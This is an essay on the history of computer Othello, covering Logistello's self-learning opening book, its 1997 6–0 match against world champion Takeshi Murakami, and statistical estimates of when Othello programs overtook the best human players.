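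He gives no tournament results that show how much strength the endgame solver added. Brockington thought a better solver mattered only when the gap between two programs was very large. The top programs could solve the game within a move or two of each other, so reaching the endgame with a won position was more important. A strong solver matters much more against an opponent who can't solve positions with 22 empty squares at all.

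### Learning from lost games

If a program always plays the same way, an opponent who has beaten it once can win again by repeating the same moves. This was a practical problem by the mid-1990s, because programs played each other around the clock on the Internet Othello Server, a site where people could also play.

Buro's opening book was a tree of all the games it contained, with the result stored at the end of each one. At every position along the way, the program also searched for the best move that nobody had played there and stored that move's evaluation. It then passed the values back towards the start of the game, as in an ordinary search.

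Suppose Logistello has lost a game as Black by 8 discs. The move it played at move 15 is now worth −8, and a search gives −3 for the best alternative, so the position is worth −3. The move it played at move 13 led to this position, so that move is also worth −3, assuming that White had nothing better in between. The best alternative at move 13 is worth +1, so Logistello will leave the old line there in the next game, although the more obvious mistake came at move 15.

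Logistello also uses the same tree to play the other colour. Since White won that game, it can copy White's moves when it has White. Buro points out that even a stronger opponent can get into trouble against this strategy, because he eventually has to beat his own moves.

The method works only if the program can compare an evaluation from move 13 with one from move 40. Logistello's scores allowed this, whether they were chances of winning or expected disc scores, and BILL's would have too.

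The program also expanded its book without opponents. It followed the line in which both sides made their best known moves, added new moves at the end, and updated the values. Several computers did this all day, and the self-play revealed flaws in some common openings. By 1997 the book held about 23,000 games, and in April of that year Buro had it recalculated with the new evaluation function.

As with the endgame, Buro reports no tournament between versions with and without the learning book. In the last 1995 tournament on the server, Logistello's operator started it with an incomplete book, in which several lines had no evaluations, and it lost the deciding game to Eclipse, a program by Colin Springer. Two weeks later Logistello played a 12-game match against Eclipse, winning seven games and drawing five. A single loss proves little, but programmers evidently considered the book essential.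 Brockington called opening knowledge vital at the highest level of computer play, and by 2000 all good Othello programs used some version of Buro's method.

### Against Hannibal and Keyano

*Tournament Results*, the list on Logistello's website, covers 25 tournaments between October 1993 and the program's retirement in January 1998. Logistello finished first in 18 of them (including four ties), second in six, and fourth in one. In 1994 it tied for second with Springer himself, who was playing without a program.

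Until 1996, no program matched Logistello for long. At Paderborn in 1995, it won all 13 of its games. Keyano came third there, although it ran on eight processors with about nine times the computing power of Logistello's single workstation.

Hannibal was a tougher opponent. The two programs met in the last seven tournaments of Logistello's career. The list includes rough estimates of each computer's speed, with a 33 MHz 486 PC counting as 1:

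| Tournament | Logistello's points | Hannibal's points | Speed of Logistello's computer | Speed of Hannibal's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, fourth of 1996 | 4.5 of 7 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Paderborn, 1996 | 17.5 of 20 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| Server, fifth of 1996 | 6 of 7 | 7 | 7 to 14 | 9 |
| Server, first of 1997 | 7 of 10 | 9.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Server, second of 1997 | 10 of 12 | 9.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Server, third of 1997 | 10.5 of 12 | 11 | 23 | 9 |
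| Princeton, October 1997 | 22 of 22 | 19 | 23 | 13 |

Hannibal finished ahead in four of the seven, usually on a slower computer. Logistello won at Paderborn in 1996, but Hannibal would have won if Keyano had not blundered in a won endgame against Logistello. According to Brockington, a typing error in the code that connected Keyano to its parallel search caused the blunder.

Keyano was weaker than both Logistello and Hannibal. Its evaluation combined patterns with an elaborate measure of mobility. It drew several games against Logistello, but Logistello led 3–0 when the two programmers broke off a match in May 1996. Keyano did better against Hannibal, drawing both of their games in the final round of the April 1997 tournament. Those draws allowed Logistello to overtake Hannibal and win the tournament.

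The third tournament of 1997 is the best evidence of Logistello's progress. By then the program had the new evaluation function, Multi-ProbCut and a 500 MHz DEC Alpha workstation that searched 280,000 positions per second. It drew both games with Hannibal and finished half a point behind. The improvements Buro had measured were therefore real but smaller in practice than they looked, because he had measured them against older versions of his own program while his rivals were also improving.

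Most of Logistello's progress came from better methods rather than faster hardware. Its computer in 1997 was about six times as fast as the one it used in 1993. By Buro's measurements, the new evaluation function was equivalent to a tenfold increase in speed, and Multi-ProbCut to a 25-fold increase over full search.

Logistello won all 22 of its games at a tournament in Princeton in October 1997, two months after the match with Murakami. Hannibal came second with 19 points, and Spock, a French program, came third with 15.5. Buro retired Logistello the following January to make way for newer programs. By April 1998, Hannibal was probably the highest-rated Othello program, according to the web page *Keyano (Othello)* (1998).

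## The 1997 match between Logistello and Takeshi Murakami

In the summer of 1997, Logistello played two of Japan's best Othello players. It beat Tetsuya Nakajima 2–0 on 31 July and Takeshi Murakami, the reigning world champion, 6–0 between 4 and 7 August. Before then, no world champion had played a match of several games against a strong program. The last one known to have faced programs in a tournament was Inoue, at Northwestern in 1980.

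### Why it took seventeen years

Cerf had ruled out a match with IAGO in 1981. In BYTE's May 1993 issue, Hans Berliner claimed that human Othello players sensed they might lose and were "refusing all computer challenges". Berliner was an artificial intelligence researcher at Carnegie Mellon whose backgammon program had beaten the world champion.

A French player sent the article to Murakami, who was furious. Murakami writes that, as far as he knew, Berliner had not invited any of the top Japanese players, and that they would not have refused out of fear. He took the claim as an insult and wrote to Berliner that he would accept a challenge from any player, "living or otherwise".

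Both men may have been right about the players they knew. Cerf's refusal was in print, and the American programmers had probably asked the players they could easily reach. The strongest players lived in Japan, and there is no sign that anyone had asked them. Some people were happy to play programs even outside Japan, as Colin Springer did in one of the events in *Tournament Results*.

Berliner accepted Murakami's offer and tried to arrange a match, but his wife fell ill and he found too few sponsors, so it never took place. Murakami doesn't name the program he would have played, though BILL is a reasonable guess because it came from Berliner's university. The lack of sponsors is not very surprising, since somebody had to pay for the trip and Murakami, though a strong player, had no world title in 1993.

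Buro contacted Murakami in 1995 and asked whether he was still interested in playing. They agreed to play as soon as possible but had not done so by November 1996, when Murakami won the world championship in Tokyo.

Murakami nearly lost the semifinal to Garry Edmead of England. In the first game, he was feverish but had a winning position with about half the board full. The right move was b7, which would have let Edmead take the corner at a8. Murakami didn't see why he should give up an edge, so he played g6 and lost 33–31. He won the second game. In the third, with seven squares left and less than two minutes on either clock, he found the only winning move, g7, which gave Edmead the corner at h8 and then the whole right-hand edge. Edmead finished with all four corners but lost 35–29.

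Murakami could find a deep sacrifice under extreme pressure, but he could also miss one in a won position. A program that solves its endgames doesn't make that mistake late in a game.

Buro phoned Murakami a few days after the final to congratulate him. The match would now be against the world champion, and Buro promised that the NEC Research Institute would pay for Murakami and his wife to come to Princeton the following August.

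### The two games against Nakajima

Before facing Murakami, Logistello played two games against Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just become Meijin, or "master", by winning one of Japan's most prestigious tournaments. Matthew Ginsberg had invited good programs and players of several popular games to a "Hall of Champions" held alongside AAAI-97, an artificial intelligence conference in Providence, Rhode Island. According to *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997), the two games took place on the Internet Othello Server, with 30 minutes per side.

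Logistello played White in the first game and won 39–25. At move 30 it played b2, an X-square, and Murakami could have taken the corner at a1 immediately, but he waited until move 49. Each side took two corners, and Logistello made the last move of the game.

The second game was much closer. Logistello had Black and stayed in its opening book until move 29, in a line that the book rated as nearly level. A few moves later it began a selective endgame search, whose result changed several times before it settled on a narrow win for Black. (This also suggests that the 1997 program already had some form of EndCut.)

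Logistello played two X-squares in this game, g2 at move 33 and g7 at move 41. Nakajima took the corner at h1 straight after the second one. The published comments explain these moves as a way to gain mobility and parity, and the end of the game shows what they gained. White makes the last move of any game in which nobody passes, so Nakajima should have had it. Logistello took the other three corners late in the game, beginning with h8 at move 55, and the last three moves went like this:

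| Move | Player | Square | Discs flipped | Logistello–Nakajima after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Nakajima | b7 | 1 | 21–41 |
| 59 | Logistello | a1 | 6 | 28–35 |
| 60 | Logistello | b2 | 6 | 35–29 |

Nakajima led by 20 discs with two squares left, but he lost the game. After move 59 it was his turn, and only b2 was empty. To play there he needed a white disc on the diagonal towards h8, but Logistello held every square of it. He had to pass, and Logistello filled the last square. Nakajima could not have avoided this at move 58, because b7 was his only legal move.

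### The conditions in Princeton

The match with Murakami was a more serious test. *Match Rules* gave each side two hours per game, four times what Nakajima had. Murakami drew lots for his colour in the first game, and colours then alternated. The players had to finish all six games whatever the score because, as *Frequently asked questions about the match* explains, a 4–2 result would mean something very different from 6–0.

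More time helps both the human and the program. According to Buro, Logistello could search during its opponent's turns, so it could use Murakami's thinking time as well as its own.

They played on an ordinary board. Buro sat opposite Murakami, typed in Murakami's moves, and placed and flipped the discs for Logistello. If Buro flipped the wrong discs and pressed the clock before correcting them, Murakami got five extra minutes for the disturbance. Murakami also got to choose the clock. Logistello's time kept running during technical faults, unless the power failed. But the rules let NEC replace the computer or even the program mid-game, as long as it wasn't Murakami's turn. The tournament director was David Parsons, who had also commented on Nakajima's games.

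Logistello ran on a PC with a single Pentium Pro processor. *About the players*, which Buro put online before the match, gives the processor's speed as 233 MHz, as does Althoefer (1997) in *Othello man machine match*, a series of Usenet posts written during the match. Some accounts give 200 MHz, probably because Buro published his search speeds for a 200 MHz chip. If search speed rose in proportion to clock speed, Logistello looked at about 186,000 positions per second in the middle game.

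IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May, used hundreds of special chips to search more than 200 million positions per second, about a thousand times as many as Logistello. Logistello didn't play the match on the fastest computer available to Buro, the DEC Alpha on which he had been running it since May.

The prize money was also much smaller than in the chess match, at $4,000 compared with $1.1 million for Kasparov and Deep Blue. Chess experts had helped IBM tune Deep Blue's evaluation and prepare its openings. Nobody did this for Logistello, and Buro left its openings alone because, he wrote, he was a lousy Othello player.

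Kasparov had also had almost nothing to prepare from. Murakami had hundreds of Logistello's games, and Buro had published all of the program's methods.

This was fair, but it probably helped Murakami less than it seems. Since May 1996, Logistello had chosen its book moves partly at random, so Murakami couldn't count on it to repeat an opening. Most of the published games were also played before that spring's improvements, when the program was weaker and had a different book. Murakami studied the games and found no weakness to exploit. He concluded that he had a very slim chance of winning the match and hoped to take at least one game.

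Althoefer writes, however, that until 3 August, the day before the match began, several strong players still claimed that humans were better than programs under fair conditions with money at stake. The Princeton match had both, although $4,000 was not a large sum.

### The six games

The scores in Althoefer's posts are:

| Game | Murakami's colour | Logistello–Murakami | Disc difference |
|---|---|---|---|
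| 1 | Black | 48–16 | 32 |
| 2 | White | 48–16 | 32 |
| 3 | Black | 38–26 | 12 |
| 4 | White | 55–9 | 46 |
| 5 | Black | 38–26 | 12 |
| 6 | White | 37–27 | 10 |

Logistello won by an average score of 44–20. Two games in Murakami's 1996 semifinal had been decided by two and six discs, but no game against Logistello was closer than ten. Nakajima had come closer, losing by six discs with a much shorter time limit.

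The fourth game decided the match. Murakami, who was then the world champion, writes that he had never lost so completely and defencelessly to a human player. Earlier in the same article, though, he describes finishing with fewer than ten discs once before, in a loss about as heavy. That was sixteen years earlier, when he was a high school student in his home town and played a second-dan player who was giving an exhibition in a department store.

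Apart from that game, the margins got smaller. Murakami may have become more used to his opponent, or the openings may have suited him better, but six games are too few to tell. A ten-disc loss also doesn't mean he was close to winning, because once a program has calculated that it will win, the remaining moves affect only the margin.

Murakami thought he was usually in difficulty long before that point. He found it very hard to leave the opening with even a level position, because Logistello had discovered effective lines through self-play that people had overlooked or dismissed. In the middle game he looked 10 to 15 plies ahead along several lines, which he considered about the human limit, while Logistello searched promising lines much deeper.

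### Move 35 of the fifth game

The best-documented moment of the match comes from the fifth game. Murakami, as Black, had just played h3, the 35th move. He had about 24 discs and Logistello had 14. The diagram in his article shows 38 discs, but there should be 39 after 35 moves. All four corners were empty, and neither player could take one on the next move. Each side had about a dozen legal moves.

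The game was open by every measure that a beginner's book or IAGO would have used. Neither player was short of moves or about to lose a corner, and 25 squares were still empty.

Logistello searched for about three minutes and played h5, a quiet edge move that flipped only one disc. The search had established that White would win by at least 34–30. Perfect play could have given White a larger win, because the search had looked only for a win, not for the best possible score.

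Murakami knew only that he seemed to be a little behind. He had 12 moves left, and none of them could win the game unless the program had a fault. He lost 38–26, four discs worse than the minimum that Logistello had calculated. He may have made a mistake in those 12 moves, or 38–26 may have been the best he could have done.

The position also shows how unequal the endgame was. Even if the search had found a win for Black, Murakami would have had to play nearly all of his remaining moves correctly against a program that could check every one of them. He had rarely seen two people both play their last 12 moves without a mistake. To beat Logistello, he would have needed a lead after 35 moves large enough to survive his own errors, and he didn't get one in any of the six games.

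### Reporters, sceptics and worried players

The match got far more attention than Buro and Murakami could have expected when they agreed to play. All six of Japan's main television networks sent crews to Princeton, and many newspaper reporters came too. Murakami attributes the attention to his own world title and Kasparov's defeat in May. Many viewers in Japan wanted to know whether another human champion would lose to a computer.

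The match was planned before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though some of the press assumed that NEC was copying IBM. Buro had approached Murakami in 1995, and Murakami promised to play in August 1997 a few days after the championship of November 1996, half a year before Kasparov lost. GameSpot's *NEC Jumps on IBM Coattails* presented the match as following Deep Blue's victory, and NEC no doubt enjoyed the publicity.

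Othello was still easy to overlook outside Japan. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997), which Science News published two days before the first game, opens by listing tic-tac-toe, checkers and chess as the games that computers had conquered. Two weeks later the magazine printed *Top Othello Player Loses to Computer* (Science News, 1997).

People who knew the programs were not surprised by the result. When a reader of Althoefer's posts asked whether anyone had expected 6–0, Jay Scott, who ran a website about machine learning in games, replied that a single win for Murakami would have been surprising. He thought the top programs were about as far ahead of the best humans as Kasparov was ahead of a chess player rated 2,000. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, and the usual rating formula predicts that a player rated 800 points lower will score about one point in a hundred games. Scott's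 comparison was informal, and he made it after he knew the score.

Althoefer agreed with him but thought the match had been worth playing because some strong players had refused to believe it. He expected a few to keep claiming they were better than the machines, as some checkers players had.

Before the match, some players in Japan had tried to talk Murakami out of it. They were afraid that if he lost, people around the world would decide that Othello was as simple as it looks and not worth playing seriously. His world title added to the worry, since a loss would now be a defeat for the game's best player. Murakami shared the concern, but he thought nothing would damage a champion's authority more than refusing a challenge for fear of losing. He also hoped the match would introduce the game to Americans, most of whom knew little about it.

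Three years later he still thought he had been right. The numbers he gives provide some support for this, although they reflect serious players more than the public. He had faced a field of 22 at the 1996 world championship, and the 1999 championship in Milan drew 34 players from 15 countries. Murakami won the title again in 1998.

Murakami was calm about losing. He thought Kasparov had good reason to be frustrated by his loss to Deep Blue, because Kasparov was probably still the better player and would have won under better conditions. Murakami himself had no such regret, because he had played as well as he could and thought he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger. He admired Buro and planned to use programs as teachers for the rest of his life.

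Murakami told a Washington Post reporter by telephone that he had been like Carl Lewis, the Olympic sprinter, competing with a motorcycle. The newspaper quoted him as saying "a car" instead of "Carl Lewis". He went back to teaching English in Tokyo, where he often told his students about the misquotation to remind them to work on their pronunciation.

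## When programs overtook the best human players

In 1980 a program beat a reigning champion in a single game for the first time. Cerf, then world champion, wrote in 1981 that the best programs were at least equal to the best people. At some point after that, programs became clearly stronger, and Logistello showed this by winning a match in 1997. The date when programs overtook people could therefore be put as early as 1980 or as late as 1997, depending on which of these events is used as the measure.

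### One win in 1980

According to later accounts, The Moor won one of its six games against Inoue. If that is right, and the program had the same chance p of winning each game, a 95 percent confidence interval for p excludes values so low that winning even one game would be very unlikely, and values so high that winning only one would be very unlikely.

If p is the program's chance of winning each game, its chance of at least one win in six games is 1 − (1 − p)^6, which falls to 2.5 percent when p falls to 0.4 percent. Its chance of at most one win is (1 − p)^6 + 6p(1 − p)^5, which falls to 2.5 percent when p rises to 64 percent. One win in six games is therefore consistent both with a program that beats the champion about once in 240 games and with one that is stronger than he is.

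Inoue more likely played six programs once each. The Moor's record would then be one win in one game, which rules out only a chance of winning below 2.5 percent. A first win also tends to come early when many programs play the champion. If each of six programs has a 10 percent chance of beating him, he will lose at least one of the six games 47 percent of the time.

The Northwestern games are more informative taken together. Inoue and Cerf each lost one game to a program. If both played all six, the programs won two games out of twelve, which is consistent with an average winning chance of 2 to 48 percent. As a group, the programs of June 1980 were therefore probably weaker than the two finalists, though the best of them may not have been.

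### Six wins in 1997

Before the match with Murakami, *Frequently asked questions about the match* promised that the result would tell whether the strongest programs were better than human players. Two equal players would produce a 6–0 win for the program only once in 64 matches. For a lower limit on Logistello's winning chance, solve p^6 = 0.05, which gives 61 percent. If the true chance were any lower, six straight wins would happen less than 5 percent of the time. (This limit is one-sided. The two-sided method used for 1980 gives 54 percent.)

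The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, turns winning chances into differences in strength. A player rated D points above his opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A score of 61 percent corresponds to a lead of about 75 points. Larger leads also fit the result:

| Elo lead | Expected score per game | Chance of winning 6–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6% |
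| 75 | 61% | 5% |
| 200 | 76% | 19% |
| 400 | 91% | 56% |
| 800 | 99% | 94% |

Jay Scott's comparison after the match implied a lead of about 800 points. The score is compatible with that, but it would also be unsurprising with a lead of about 400. Logistello would have needed 29 wins in a row to show a 90 percent winning chance with the same confidence.

The calculation assumes that draws can be ignored, that the chance of winning was the same in every game, and that no game affected the next. Murakami writes that draws are rare and that Black and White win about equally often, so draws and colours are a minor problem. It is less certain that the games were independent, because Murakami had lost the match after four games and may have played the last two differently.

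A more serious limitation is that Logistello played only one champion. If someone else in Japan was 75 points stronger than Murakami, the lower limit on Logistello's lead over that player is zero. The two wins against Nakajima help a little. Counting them makes eight wins in eight games, which would raise the limit to 69 percent, or about 135 points, but this treats the two opponents and two time limits as if they were the same.

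### What the margins add

A wide margin in a single game proves little about the players' relative strength. Murakami beat Stéphane Nicolet of France 50–13 in the first game of the 1996 world championship final, but only 35–29 in the second. The World Othello Federation reports that Seiya Kurita beat Yusuke Takanashi 49–15 in the first game of the 2025 final, although they were the two highest-ranked players in the world.

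Margins over many games give some indication of skill. *完全解析を用いた6×6オセロのハンディキャップ設計* (2025), a Japanese study of handicaps on a smaller 6×6 board, found that disc differences correlated with both win rates and rating gaps.

Logistello beat Murakami by an average of 24 discs over their six games, with a standard deviation of 15. If such margins follow a bell curve, which six games are too few to confirm, the lower limit on Logistello's winning chance rises from 61 to roughly 70 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points. The margins strengthen the case that Logistello was better, but they don't show how much better.

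### Between 1981 and 1997

Matthew Ginsberg, who organised the Hall of Champions, did not share Cerf's opinion of the early programs. He told Science News in 1997 that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level in any of the games at his event, which included Othello.

Ginsberg was speaking about seven games, and he was probably wrong about at least one other game, since Berliner's backgammon program had beaten the world champion in 1979. Cerf's opinion deserves more weight because he had played the Othello programs himself, although his two wins against ODIN in 1983 are evidence against it.

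Programs passed people in the endgame first, so part of the disagreement about when they overtook the best players may come from treating Othello as a single skill. By 1981 IAGO could play the last 13 moves perfectly, while even world champions can't reliably play the last five without a mistake.

Murakami gives an example from the 1996 world championship. David Shaman, the 1993 champion, was playing White against Karsten Feldborg of Denmark with five squares left to fill. He had four legal moves, of which one won, two drew and one lost. Shaman thought for several minutes, played h2 and drew 32–32. The winning move was g2, which leads to a 33–31 win. Murakami writes that most experienced players, including himself, would have made the same mistake.

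Programs probably overtook the best human players in the opening last, since Logistello built its opening book through self-play from 1994 onwards. In the midgame, a champion had to get far enough ahead by move 45 to win despite his own endgame mistakes. He may well have managed this against the 1981 version of IAGO.

The evidence for the following years is mostly testimony. In 1986 Lee thought the best programs were probably better than the best humans, and BILL beat Rose heavily around 1990. Murakami, looking back on 1993, says computers were already "formidable adversaries".

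A 1994 open tournament on the Internet Othello Server provides some firmer evidence. Colin Springer, playing without a program, scored four points out of five and finished level with Logistello. *Tournament Results* lists his record against Logistello as 0-1-0, which means one draw if the order is wins, draws, losses, as it is elsewhere on the page.

So a strong human could still keep up with one of the best programs for a few games. Logistello was then much weaker than in 1997. Its first tournament version searched about 16,000 positions per second, less than a tenth of its speed against Murakami.

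The list covers twelve later open tournaments on the server, from 1995 to 1997. None of the leaders in these tournaments is marked as a person playing alone. A partnership between a person and the program Kitty reached the top three in four of the tournaments, but finished ahead of Logistello only once. This suggests that unaided humans had fallen behind by about 1995, although the list doesn't show how many strong players entered.

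Another approach is to start from the program's strength in 1997 and subtract the gains Buro made in the preceding years. He measured several of his improvements by playing the new version against the previous one, and the Elo formula converts those scores into rating points. Buro's home page also lists a repair to the pattern tables in November 1996, after which the new version beat the old one 57 percent of the time.

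| Date | Improvement | Score against the earlier version | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | ProbCut | 74% | 180 |
| October 1996 | Multi-ProbCut | 72% | 160 |
| November 1996 | Repaired tables | 57% | 50 |
| March 1997 | New evaluation function | 68% | 130 |

The gains total 520 points, not counting faster hardware or the opening book. Games against an older version of the same program tend to overstate progress, so the gain against people may have been about half that, or 260 points.

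If Logistello was 800 points ahead of Murakami in 1997, as Scott's comparison implies, the 1993 version was already 280 to 540 points ahead of him. If the 1997 lead was only 150 points, the 1993 version was 110 to 370 points behind him. The date when Logistello overtook Murakami therefore depends mostly on the size of the 1997 lead, which the match measured badly.

The evidence is consistent with programs overtaking the best human players between about 1986 and 1994. IAGO and its contemporaries did not do well enough against strong humans to support an earlier date. A later date is possible, but only if Logistello's lead over Murakami was near the bottom of the range that his six defeats allow.

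### Evidence since 1997

Logistello, which had been retired, played Kenta Tominaga of Japan in 2002. According to *World Othello Championship History*, Tominaga became world champion in 2007, so he was a serious opponent. Jay Scott's website records the match but not the score, so the match can't help show when programs overtook the best human players.

Modern programs could help much more by scoring the games that champions and programs played in the 1980s. Hiroki Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* (2023) shows how far such scoring could go. Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, claims to have proved that Othello is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

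Takizawa began with all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, counting mirror images once. The program Edax estimated the result of each. He then chose 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

To check the estimates, he searched forward to positions with 36 empty squares and had Edax solve those. When Edax's answer differed from the estimate, he recorded the answer and worked out which further positions he needed to check. He repeated this until none were left. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

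The proof depends on Edax working correctly. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a 2023 forum thread started by the user ernest, one poster worried that Takizawa's changes to the program had left some risky shortcuts in place. Edax's author, Richard Delorme, replied that the program already turns off selective pruning when it solves a position. He then read the modified code and approved it. His review is a good check of the changes, but it doesn't verify the whole computation.

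In *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article for the Information Processing Society of Japan, Yamana (2024) warned that nobody had yet peer-reviewed or replicated the claim that Othello had been solved. Yamana also noted that expert players already expected a draw. The claim is probably right, but it still rests on one computation.

The solution is also limited. Although Takizawa's program never loses, it isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a stronger standard, under which a program must also play perfectly after any mistake by its opponent. For Othello, Takizawa has met this standard only on a 6×6 board.

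If perfect play leads to a draw, the final disc difference in each game of the 1997 match equals the discs the loser gave away through mistakes minus those the winner gave away. Murakami would then have given away 24 more discs per game than Logistello, or about 0.8 per move.

The same measurement would work for earlier players. Takizawa's positions with 36 empty squares required searching about a billion positions on average. In a test that Delorme posted, Edax searched 43 million positions per second on a single thread, and at that speed one would take about 24 seconds on average. Close positions can take far longer, and finding the exact score takes longer than finding out who wins.

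Even so, a modern computer could check most of a championship game from move 24 onwards. Comparing the champions of 1986 or 1990 with BILL in this way would be a much better guide than testimony to when programs overtook the best human players, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Programs have kept improving. Yamana and Hoshino (2026), in *Compressing the Evaluation Function With Small-Scale Deep Learning on Othello*, describe a program that can beat Edax 4.6, which they consider one of the world's strongest. They say an evaluation function usually has 10 to 40 million values, compared with about 1.5 million in Logistello. They used a small neural network to reduce theirs to 6.4 percent of its original size, and the program played better than before. Results like these compare programs with each other, so they don't show when the best human fell behind.

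### When programs passed beginners

How long programs took to overtake the full range of human players also depends on when they passed beginners. Readers could still beat Duda's 1977 program, but by July 1980 Frey's program, which chose moves from a ranked list of squares, regularly beat adult beginners. Programs therefore passed beginners between 1977 and 1980.

| End of the crossing | Years since 1977 | Years since 1980 |
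|---|---|---|
| Cerf's claim of parity, 1981 | 4 | 1 |
| Likely superiority in strength, 1986–1994 | 9–17 | 6–14 |
| Match against Murakami, 1997 | 20 | 17 |

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has estimated when programs overtook the best human players in other games. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, with human players ranging from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest recorded. It finds that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

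There are no comparable ratings for checkers, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on wins against people. It dates beginner level to about 1956, or 1961 at the latest, and superhuman level to 1994, a gap of about 38 years, or 33 using the later date. Even the longest estimate for Othello, 20 years, is much shorter.

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, checkers, StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease, but none of Othello. A related project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, could not tell when some programs passed beginners because researchers had tested them only against experts. In Othello, it is fairly clear when programs passed beginners, but harder to tell when they passed the best players, because after 1981 they played many games against each other and very few recorded games against top players.

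### Before or after chess and checkers

Going by the date of the decisive match, programs overtook the best human players later in Othello than in chess or checkers. Logistello beat Murakami three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and three years after the date AI Impacts gives for checkers. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* accordingly puts Othello among the games in which programs overtook humans later than they did in chess.

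But the same essay estimates Deep Blue's rating at about 2850, compared with 2837 for the best living player. A lead of 13 points gives an expected score of 52 percent, so Deep Blue was roughly equal to the best human chess players when it won. Logistello was probably well ahead of the best human Othello players by then, but there had been no match to test this.

*Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses "superhuman" only for programs that always win. By that standard, it dates superhuman chess to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's match. Logistello's 6–0 win fits the definition, but six games are too few to show that a program always wins.

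A short match can also make a program look weaker than it is. At the Hall of Champions, two days before Logistello beat Nakajima, the checkers program Chinook only tied a two-game match with Ron King, according to *1997 Man vs. Machine Exhibition Match* (1997). Two games are too few to change the date when programs overtook the best checkers players, just as a single win in 1980 is not enough to make that year the date for Othello.

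Judged by playing strength, Othello programs probably overtook the best human players before chess programs did. They probably did so before checkers programs too, but if it happened as late as 1994, it was in the same year as in checkers.

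## Why Othello programs overtook people early and quickly

Programs probably overtook the best Othello players between 1986 and 1994, earlier than in chess and perhaps earlier than in checkers. They also went from beginner level to the top in at most 17 years, while AI Impacts gives at least 33 years for checkers and about 49 for chess. These two facts need separate explanations, because anything that made the best players easier to beat would make the date earlier, but the time programs took to go from beginner level to the top also depends on when programmers started.

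### Boards that are hard to picture

An Othello move flips at least one disc and can flip as many as 18, whereas a move in chess or go usually changes one thing on the board. In Murakami's example, Black holds the corners a1, h1 and h8, and White holds every square on the lines between those corners and a8. Playing a8 then flips six discs each along the left edge, the bottom edge and the long diagonal.

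A player who looks ahead has to keep track of which discs change colour after every move. If he remembers one disc in the wrong colour, the next move he plans may not be legal. Murakami writes that this happens to seasoned players, who find that they can't play on a square they had counted on, or that a move also flips discs in a direction they had missed. A program keeps an exact copy of the board in memory, which Murakami compares to trying moves on a second set, something the rules forbid people to do. Buro, who was on the other side of the match, also thought looking ahead was harder for people in Othello than in chess, and gave the same reason in *Frequently asked questions about the match*.

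David Shaman's draw with Karsten Feldborg in 1996, when he missed a win with five squares left, shows how much trouble this causes. He was playing White and trailed 21–38. The five empty squares were b1 on one side of the board and g1, h1, g2 and h2 around the top right corner. He could play anywhere except h1. This is how the winning line compares with the one he played:

| Move | Winning line | White–Black | Line played | White–Black |
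|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White g2, flips 1 | 23–37 | White h2, flips 2 | 24–36 |
| 2 | Black h2, flips 5 | 18–43 | Black h1, flips 5 | 19–42 |
| 3 | White h1, flips 2 | 21–41 | White b1, flips 1 | 21–41 |
| 4 | White b1, flips 1 | 23–40 | Black g2, flips 3 | 18–45 |
| 5 | White g1, flips 9 | 33–31 | White g1, flips 13 | 32–32 |

After three moves the count is 21–41 in both lines, but in the winning line Black can't move again. The two squares left are b1 and g1. Every disc next to b1 is black, so Black can't flip anything by playing there. The only white discs next to g1 are h1 and h2, which have no square beyond them. Black has to pass twice, and White fills both squares. In the line Shaman chose, g2 is still open and Black can play there.

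The winning move looks bad because it is an X-square beside an empty corner. Black can take the corner immediately, but he would then lose 35–29. The move that looks safest is b1, a square Black can't use, but it loses 38–26 because it leaves Black without a legal move, so White has to move again and open up the top right corner. The remaining choice, g1, draws.

The whole ending contains only about thirty different sequences of moves, yet Murakami doesn't count the missed win as a blunder.

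This is good evidence that people play Othello endings badly, but weaker evidence that they play them worse than the endings of other games. Murakami asks in what other board game world-class players can't get the last five moves right, but he doesn't try to answer. Neither he nor Buro measured anything.

Strong players can also look far ahead despite the flipping. In his match with Logistello, Murakami looked 10 to 15 plies ahead along the few lines he chose, deeper than the average search of IAGO or BILL in the 1980s. But the flipping made him less reliable, and a close game gives a player many chances to get a detail wrong.

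The difficulty of picturing future boards probably hurts experts more than beginners. A beginner who just flips as many discs as he can isn't looking ahead, so he doesn't make this kind of mistake. If that is right, the difficulty weakens the best players without weakening beginners much, which would help explain why programs overtook the best players early and why they took little time to get there from beginner level.

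### Ten moves a turn

An Othello player has about 10 legal moves on an average turn and a chess player about 35. The difference grows with every ply. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to examine roughly 2 · b^(d/2) final positions to search an even number of plies d, where b is the number of legal moves. For twelve plies this gives

- 2 · 10^6, or 2 million, in Othello;
- 2 · 35^6, or 3.7 billion, in chess.

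The chess search is about 1,800 times as large as the Othello search, which fits the 1997 matches well. According to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, Deep Blue and Logistello both looked about 13 plies ahead, not counting extensions of selected lines. Deep Blue searched about a thousand times as many positions per second to reach that depth. Buro estimated in 2000 that matching the human chess champion took hardware equal to about 2,000 ordinary PCs.

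A factor of 1,800 is about eleven doublings of computer speed, enough to put Othello programs many years ahead of chess programs even if the games were otherwise alike.

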